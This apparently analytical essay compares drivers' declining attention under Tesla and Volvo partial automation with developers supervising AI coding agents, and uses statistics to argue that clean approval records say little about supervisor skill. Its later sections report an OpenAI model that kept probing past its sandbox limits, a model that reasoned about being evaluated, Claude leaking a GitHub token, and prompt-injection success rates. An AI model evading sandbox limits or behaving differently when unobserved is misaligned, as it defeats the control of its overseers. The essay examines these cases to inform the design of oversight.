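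Tesla drivers can now see how far they have gone without intervening, and their longest streak, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*. These statistics are the nearest thing to a reward for experience. Jalopnik's *Tesla Gamifies The Advanced Driver-Assistance Software It Wrongly Calls 'Full Self-Driving'* warns that such features will put more distracted drivers on the road. A streak also gives drivers a small reason not to brake when they are unsure, although Tesla's manual says that taking over is expected and doesn't count against them.

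### Regulation in late 2026

US regulators have pushed Tesla to monitor drivers more closely, though much of their attention has gone to how the cars drive. In February 2023, six weeks after Musk's tweet, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with Full Self-Driving Beta because the software could roll through stop signs or drive straight on from a turn-only lane (Krisher, 2023, *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*). Later that year, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to make sure drivers paid more attention when using Autopilot.

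Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes two more recent NHTSA investigations. One covers 2.9 million cars and concerns traffic violations and crashes. The other, which NHTSA escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million cars and concerns whether the system fails to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility.

In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transportation secretary whether Tesla's driver-monitoring camera still works when a driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens. He cited an NBC News report that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. Tesla's manual states that the monitoring stays active when the driver wears sunglasses. But *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that sunglasses or a piece of paper can defeat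 the monitoring. It also reports that police in Ottawa caught another sleeping driver in November.

*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that one owner told NBC he sleeps while the system drives. "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away," he said. This illustrates trust growing faster than it should, but the videos don't show how common sleeping is or whether experienced drivers do it more. The owner also attributed the change to better software, which could tempt a new driver just as easily.

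The Dutch regulator approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving in April 2026 after 18 months of assessment, and five more EU countries have accepted its certificate. Drivers in these countries must take a tutorial and pass a quiz before turning the system on. The quiz can show that drivers know the rules, but it can't show whether they will still be watching the road a year later. In *Article 39*, Tesla asked for permission not to prompt drivers to put their hands on the wheel on highways whenever the system can monitor them visually. That condition depends on what the camera can see at the time, however many miles the driver has done.

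### Volunteers filmed for four weeks

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers and filmed them for a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) gives results for 10 people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from traffic. After IIHS corrected errors in how it had coded the video, the results showed that drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

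*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from those 10 drivers and added 19 more. It measured the share of driving time spent on distracting tasks that used the eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, eating or adjusting the car's controls. The figures cover only driving above 25 mph on highways and similar roads.

| Share of time spent on distracting tasks | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
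|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first fortnight, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. In another study reported by AAA, the US motoring organisation, people new to partial automation also paid more attention than usual at first, possibly because they didn't know what to expect. By the second fortnight, distraction with Pilot Assist had more than tripled in both groups of Volvo drivers.

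From the beginning, Group C was distracted about a third of the time. Its members did more highway driving and used the automation more than the other groups. Their training had emphasised the automation's benefits, while the other groups' training had emphasised its limits. Volvo had also updated the software. Any of these could explain the difference, so the study can't show that heavier use caused it. The training is an interesting possibility because it would be much easier to change than people's tendency to relax.

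The figure of 17 for hands off the wheel compares the odds with Pilot Assist to those in manual driving in the second fortnight. Group A's drivers had both hands off for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight and 6.2% in the second, an increase of about tenfold in the odds in the reanalysis (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 33). Group B's drivers almost never took both hands off the wheel.

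There is also very little data. The 29 drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined total of only about 31 hours of the driving analysed, or around 2,000 miles at their average speed. Group B's result for the second fortnight comes from about 36 minutes of driving, and they were distracted for about 9 of those minutes. The direction of the change is believable because two groups showed it, but its size is very uncertain.

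### Learning to answer the reminder

IIHS's Tesla study shows how experience can make drivers look more attentive than they are. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Model 3 for a month, covering a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated.

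From the first week to the fourth, the number of initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%, so a reminder became about 70% less likely to escalate. Drivers responded faster, but they also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder. After a reminder stopped, they let go of the wheel again sooner than they had at first.

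This counts strongly against a rule based on experience. These drivers were improving on the measure that leads to a strikeout, while the video showed them paying less attention. A driver who reached 10,000 miles at the same rate would have nudged the steering wheel in answer to about 3,200 reminders. IIHS president David Harkey said that people trained to think a nudge every few seconds counts as paying attention will do exactly that.

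The study had only 14 participants, so a few could have a large effect on the averages. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 cases in which the warnings escalated to a lockout. The cars also relied on the wheel sensor alone, so the study provides no direct evidence about Tesla's camera. Looking away from the road without triggering a warning is harder with a camera, and in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, the attention reminders in Full Self-Driving did almost as well as those in the best systems. Drivers can still learn ways around a camera, and Popa reports that some have used doll heads and photographs of themselves.

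### Owners and newer users

The best-known comparison of experienced and newer users comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, and Virginia Tech. *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019) used video from two earlier studies. One followed 50 cars driven by their owners for a year, and the other lent cars to 120 people for four weeks each.

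*Driver Assistance Systems May Cause Distracted Driving* reports that the owners were nearly twice as likely to drive distracted with the systems on as with them off. But the people with borrowed cars were less likely to be distracted with the systems on, according to Safe Car News. Together with the Volvo results, these findings suggest that people start out careful and relax as they get used to the technology.

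Two problems weaken this comparison between owners and drivers of borrowed cars. First, Dunn and colleagues sampled the two groups differently, which is why they analysed them separately. For the owners, they matched each clip with the systems on to a clip of the same driver with them off, on the same day of the week and at a similar time and speed. For the borrowed cars, they took a clip from every period of use above 40 mph with visible lane markings, and did no matching. Second, the owners had chosen to buy cars with these features, so they may have trusted them from the start.

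Experience was linked to worse driving on some measures but not others. Owners made errors of judgement, mostly speeding, in 11% of clips when the systems were on, compared with 17.5% when they were available but off. In the borrowed cars, people sped more with the systems on. Owners may have learned to let the car hold a sensible speed while they paid less attention to the road.

None of these studies tests what happens to attention at 10,000 miles. Drivers in the Tesla study averaged under 900 miles each on Autopilot. The year-long study had time to track changes, but its published results compare driving with the systems on and off, not a driver's first months and last. Attention might keep falling after the first month, level off, or recover after a frightening mistake. The studies do show that the first few weeks, when drivers seem to be most careful, are a poor guide to how they will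 behave later.

### From distraction to crashes

A driver can be distracted without being about to crash. Someone who has used the system for years may look at a phone only on an empty, straight road and put it down when traffic thickens, which would be a form of calibrated trust. The Volvo study doesn't report what the traffic was like when drivers looked away, so its results could fit either this driver or one who looks away at random.

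Inattention is still worrying. IIHS notes that the longer a driver's attention wanders, the higher the odds of a crash. Ian Reagan, who led the Volvo research, said that in every investigation he had seen of a fatal crash involving partial automation, disengagement was found to be a major factor. That is strong evidence that inattention contributes to some deaths, but it doesn't show how often inattention leads to a crash, because investigators don't study the trips that distracted drivers complete safely.

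Public crash records can't show how much experience matters. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) takes its cases from federal filings, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn from them. A report that the system was on doesn't show whether it caused the crash or how long the driver had used it. Years without an accident are also weak evidence that a driver is careful, because serious crashes are rare even among careless drivers.

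The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a larger project, with more than 230 drivers, each filmed for up to 18 months. The project will examine the role of distraction in crashes and near crashes, and whether drivers turn the automation on because they plan to do something else. Comparing each driver's early and late months would test the case for a mileage threshold better than any study so far, but the published plan doesn't mention this comparison.

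### How cars differ from coding agents

Electrek cites research in which drivers needed 5 to 8 seconds to re-engage after an automated system handed back control. At 70 mph, a car travels about 155 to 250 metres in that time. A permission prompt pauses the work until the user answers, so a driver is more like a developer who has turned prompts off and has to interrupt. The vigilance decrement affects both.

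As the software improves, drivers get less practice at interrupting it. According to Electrek, recent versions of Full Self-Driving go a couple of thousand miles between critical interventions. At that rate, a driver would make only about five in 10,000 miles. An experienced developer who still reads a few risky prompts a week probably gets more practice than that, even if most turn out to be harmless.

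A developer can undo most of an agent's mistakes. Many driving errors also do no lasting harm, because the driver corrects the steering or another car makes room, but a collision can't be undone. A coding tool can also keep its prompts for irreversible actions. Monitoring in a car can't be limited as neatly to the risky moments, because a quiet stretch of road can become dangerous within seconds.

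While a developer who runs an agent in a container with nothing valuable inside mostly risks their own time, a driver who stops paying attention also endangers passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars. Those people had no say in whether the driver had earned lighter monitoring. According to Krisher, NHTSA had sent investigators to 35 Tesla crashes with suspected use of automated systems by February 2023. Nineteen people died in those crashes, including two motorcyclists.

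Coding agents can harm strangers too. If a developer lets an agent clear the live customer database, the customers lose their records without having agreed to the risk. For actions like this, the comparison with cars is fairly close, and the developer's willingness to take the risk isn't enough reason to remove the check.

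## Whether a clean record shows good supervision

A developer who has approved 2,000 requests without an accident may be good at spotting dangerous commands, or the agent may have proposed hardly any. A clean record, meaning a history of approvals with no known harm, depends on both the developer's skill and the agent's behavior, and mostly on the agent's behavior when dangerous commands are rare.

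### Two thousand requests without an accident

As before, let $d$ be the danger rate and $c$ the catch rate. A request leads to harm if it is dangerous and the developer approves it, which has probability $d(1-c)$. If requests are independent of each other and someone notices every harm, the chance of a clean record after $n$ requests is

$$\bigl(1-d(1-c)\bigr)^n \approx e^{-nd(1-c)}$$

Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous. A careful developer catches 90% of the dangerous ones, and a careless developer catches 5%, about the rate among Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts. Over 2,000 requests, the careful developer has a 98% chance of a clean record and the careless one 83%. The gap is small because there is an 82% chance that none of the requests is dangerous.

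If an employer initially thinks the developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, the clean record raises the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to 54% (0.98/(0.98 + 0.83)). The 50% starting estimate may be too high. If only one developer in seven is careful, the same record raises the chance from 14% to 16%.

A longer record is better evidence. For a clean record to favour "careful" by 20 to 1, the number of requests has to reach

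$$\frac{\ln 20}{0.0001 \times (0.90-0.05)} \approx 35{,}000$$

According to Anthropic, permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. At 50 a day, 35,000 requests would take nearly three working years, and at 200 a day about eight months. By then, even the careful developer would have a 30% chance of having approved something dangerous, so requiring a clean record that long would exclude almost a third of good supervisors.

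A more dangerous agent makes the record much more informative:

| Danger rate | Careful developer has a clean record | Careless developer has a clean record | Chance the developer is careful, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 83% | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 15% | 85% |

An employer usually won't know which row applies. If both danger rates are equally likely at the start, 2,000 clean requests raise the chance that the developer is careful and the chance that the agent is the safer one to 65% each. The record mainly lowers the probability of a careless developer with the riskier agent, from 25% to 5%.

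Assuming the worst about the agent makes the supervisor look better, so it isn't the cautious choice it might seem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe a similar problem in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false positives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if they used a cautious upper limit for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% if they used their best estimate of it. They recommend working with the whole range of plausible values instead of a single pessimistic one.

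### Harm that nobody notices

The figures so far assume that every accident comes to light. If people notice only a share $h$ of the harm, the chance of a clean record becomes

$$e^{-nd(1-c)h}$$

With a danger rate of 1 in 1,000 and $h$ at 20%, the careful developer has a clean record 96% of the time and the careless one 68%. The employer's confidence that the developer is careful then rises only to 58%, compared with 85% when all harm is visible.

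Some kinds of harm are easier to notice than others. Customers would complain within minutes if their records vanished. But Anthropic's log of internal incidents describes Claude uploading an engineer's GitHub login token to a computing cluster, and a mistake like that could go unnoticed for months.

Careless developers probably also notice less of the harm they cause. Suppose the careful developer discovers half of the accidents they let through, and the careless one, who rarely looks at what the agent has done, discovers 5%. If 1 in 1,000 requests is dangerous, each has a roughly 90% chance of an apparently clean record after 2,000 requests, so the record is no evidence of care.

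*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero harm how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report that they haven't had a burglary, burglary is probably rare, but such reports are much weaker evidence if only 10% of residents answer.

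Rewarding clean records could make this worse. A developer who would lose a freer setting by reporting an accident has a reason to fix the damage quietly.

### The rule of three

If nothing has gone wrong in $n$ independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. This is because the chance of seeing no failures at a rate of $p$ is about $e^{-np}$, which drops to 5% when $np$ reaches $\ln 20$, or just under 3.

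The rule is popular in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. Winkler and colleagues discuss an older example, in which 167 patients receive a new X-ray contrast agent and none has a serious reaction. The rule puts the risk below 1.8%, but the old agent's known risk is 0.15%, so the new one could still be twelve times as dangerous.

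For the developer with 2,000 clean requests, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.15% on $d(1-c)$, the rate at which dangerous actions get past the developer. It doesn't limit $c$, because a careless developer with a safe agent and a careful developer with a dangerous one can both have a rate below 0.15%.

Anyone who wants a limit on $c$ also has to know the danger rate. The rule then gives

$$c > 1-\frac{3}{nd}$$

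Here $nd$ is the average number of dangerous requests among $n$ requests. If it is 3 or less, the lower limit on the catch rate is zero or below, so a clean record doesn't rule out any catch rate. At a danger rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer's 2,000 requests contain 0.2 dangerous ones on average. Showing a catch rate above 90% would take 300,000 requests with a clean record, or thirty years at the developer's 10,000 prompts a year.

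### Clean records in hospitals and cars

*The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery* (Dimick and Welch, 2008) tested whether a clean record predicts later results, using US Medicare data on five operations that each had a death rate above 4%. For each operation, it identified the hospitals with no deaths from 1997 to 1999 and examined their results in 2000.

For four of the operations, death rates at these hospitals were not clearly different from those elsewhere. After heart bypass surgery, for example, 4.0% of patients died, compared with 5.0% at other hospitals, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For pancreatic cancer surgery, the hospitals with perfect records had a higher death rate than the others, 11.2% compared with 8.7%.

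MDedge's *Hospitals With Zero Mortality For a Procedure Had Fewer Cases* gives the likely explanation in its title. If an operation has a 5% risk of death, a hospital that does it 20 times in three years has a 36% chance of having no deaths. Hospitals that rarely do a difficult operation may also be worse at it, which could account for the pancreatic result. A rule that rewarded clean records without requiring many requests would likewise favour developers who had barely used the agent.

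In driving, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to prove themselves. For a failure rate of $F$ per mile and a confidence level of $C$, the number of failure-free miles is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

At 95% confidence, this is the rule of three solved for $n$, which is close to $3/F$. US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Police-reported and other recorded crashes are far more common, at 190 per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for crashes.

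Even these distances assume that nothing goes wrong. If the cars killed people 20% less often than human drivers do, a trial would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference, which would take the same fleet around 500 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety and recommend adding methods such as simulation and pilot studies.

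The 10,000 miles in the proposal to relax Tesla's reminders is tiny compared with these distances. At the average rate of reported crashes, a driver has a 98% chance of covering 10,000 miles without a reported crash, and at ten times that rate the chance is still 83%. These are the same percentages as for the two developers. The proposal required only miles, but also requiring no crashes would have done little to identify attentive drivers. With partial automation, the crash record also combines the car's performance with the driver's.

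### What ten planted tests can show

Planted tests are much more efficient than waiting for real dangers. If 1 in 10,000 requests is dangerous, a developer would have to answer about 100,000 requests to see ten dangerous ones.

If the pass mark is seven out of ten, the careful developer passes about 99% of the time, while the careless one has less than a one in ten million chance of passing. The careful developer is 18 times as likely to catch any single test (90% against 5%), so one catch is about as strong evidence of careful supervision as 34,000 clean requests.

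If the careless developer recognised some of the tests, and so caught 30% of the planted commands but still only 5% of real ones, they would pass about 1% of the time. The pass mark therefore still works when developers recognise a fair number of the tests.

Ten tests are much worse at separating middling supervisors from good ones. Someone who catches half of the dangers passes 17% of the time, and someone who catches 70% passes 65% of the time. It would take around 40 tests to tell a 70% catch rate from a 90% one with about a 5% risk of error either way.

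Real catches can serve the same purpose. When a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car, its developers can work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed, as Kalra and Paddock describe. A coding tool could run a refused command in a sealed workspace, as Caper does. Correctly refusing one dangerous command would be as good evidence as catching one test, provided the developer wasn't refusing everything. A record with several such refusals is far better evidence of good supervision than one that merely contains no accidents.

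### When the past stops being a guide

These calculations treat the danger rate and the catch rate as fixed, but a new model can change both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In that case, Sol's record would make Astra look more dangerous than it is.

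OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way around them. A developer with years of clean approvals would have had little or no practice at catching this behavior.

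A record on one kind of task may also be a poor guide to another. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the rate of misbehaviour for the same two OpenAI models fell from 55.4% to zero in one test that tempted them to break rules, but only by a factor of two or three in more realistic work. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to another engineer's calculation from the RAND figures, Thomas (2016) similarly wrote that the miles count only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving.

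Repeated requests also provide less evidence than the same number of different requests. Anthropic commissioned the outside firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection attacks on coding agents, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate of such attacks below about 0.4%. But if all ten runs of an attack tend to end the same way, there are effectively only 72 trials, and the limit is about 4%. Similarly, a developer's 2,000 approvals of `npm test` in one project provide little more evidence than a single approval.

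A clean record is also harder to interpret because attackers choose when and where to strike. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. At the new rate, an attacker who could make 330 independent attempts would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who has approved many harmless requests but never faced an attack has not shown that they would catch one.

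The supervisor's attention may also slip once the prompts are gone, and a record of answering prompts is weak evidence of how well someone watches a running agent.

An agent might also behave differently when it appears that nobody is checking. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that Astra mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in its written reasoning much more often than its predecessor did. This makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. It isn't evidence that coding agents behave worse once prompts are off, and an agent may not know which permission mode it is in. But a record of only approved actions can't rule out worse behaviour without prompts. Running the agent unwatched in a container, with full logging, would be a better test.

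### What the record does support

Supporters of lighter oversight can fairly reply that they want to prevent harm and don't mind whether the agent or the developer deserves the credit. By the rule of three, the rate of noticed harm from running tests is probably below 0.15% after 2,000 clean test runs, as long as the agent, the project and the level of supervision stay the same.

A clean record is a better argument for removing the prompts if the developer was careless than if the developer was careful. The careless developer caught only 5% of dangers, so the agent was already running almost unchecked, and the danger rate is probably below 0.16%. The careful developer caught 90%, so the danger rate could be as high as 1.5%, and removing the prompts could increase the rate of harm as much as tenfold.

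A limit of 0.15% still allows three accidents in 2,000 runs, which is acceptable only if an accident would do little damage. Software makers could get a tighter limit by pooling records across users. A thousand developers with 2,000 clean test runs each would give a limit of 1.5 accidents per million runs, though the real limit would be looser because many of the runs are alike. The pooled record would be a good reason to stop asking any user about test runs.

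Several recent designs loosen oversight task by task. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent for scientific computing that needs approval for every job it submits. The agent would be allowed to resubmit repaired jobs unattended only if there were evidence that it could do so reliably without human correction. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), the same sales agent can assess potential customers on its own but only draft its moves in a contract negotiation, and a person must approve large refunds whatever the agent's record elsewhere. *Soei* (2026) proposes that coding agents earn autonomy for each class of task and lose it automatically if a model upgrade makes their results worse.

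These schemes still need a way to tell a good agent from an inattentive reviewer. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes promoting an agent on a particular skill when people correct its work less often than they did three review periods earlier and the correction rate is below a set level. A person must also authorise the promotion, and the work must pass an automated quality check if one is available.

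A reviewer who stops checking carefully can satisfy both conditions on corrections. Suppose 10% of the agent's work is faulty throughout, and the reviewer corrects 90% of the faults at first but only 20% later. The correction rate falls from 9% to 2%, and the agent appears to have improved. Weber and Taneja recognise this problem and recommend periodically testing the reviewer with planted faults. Their pilot measured the quality of the agent's output but did not test whether the promotion rule loosens oversight at the right time.
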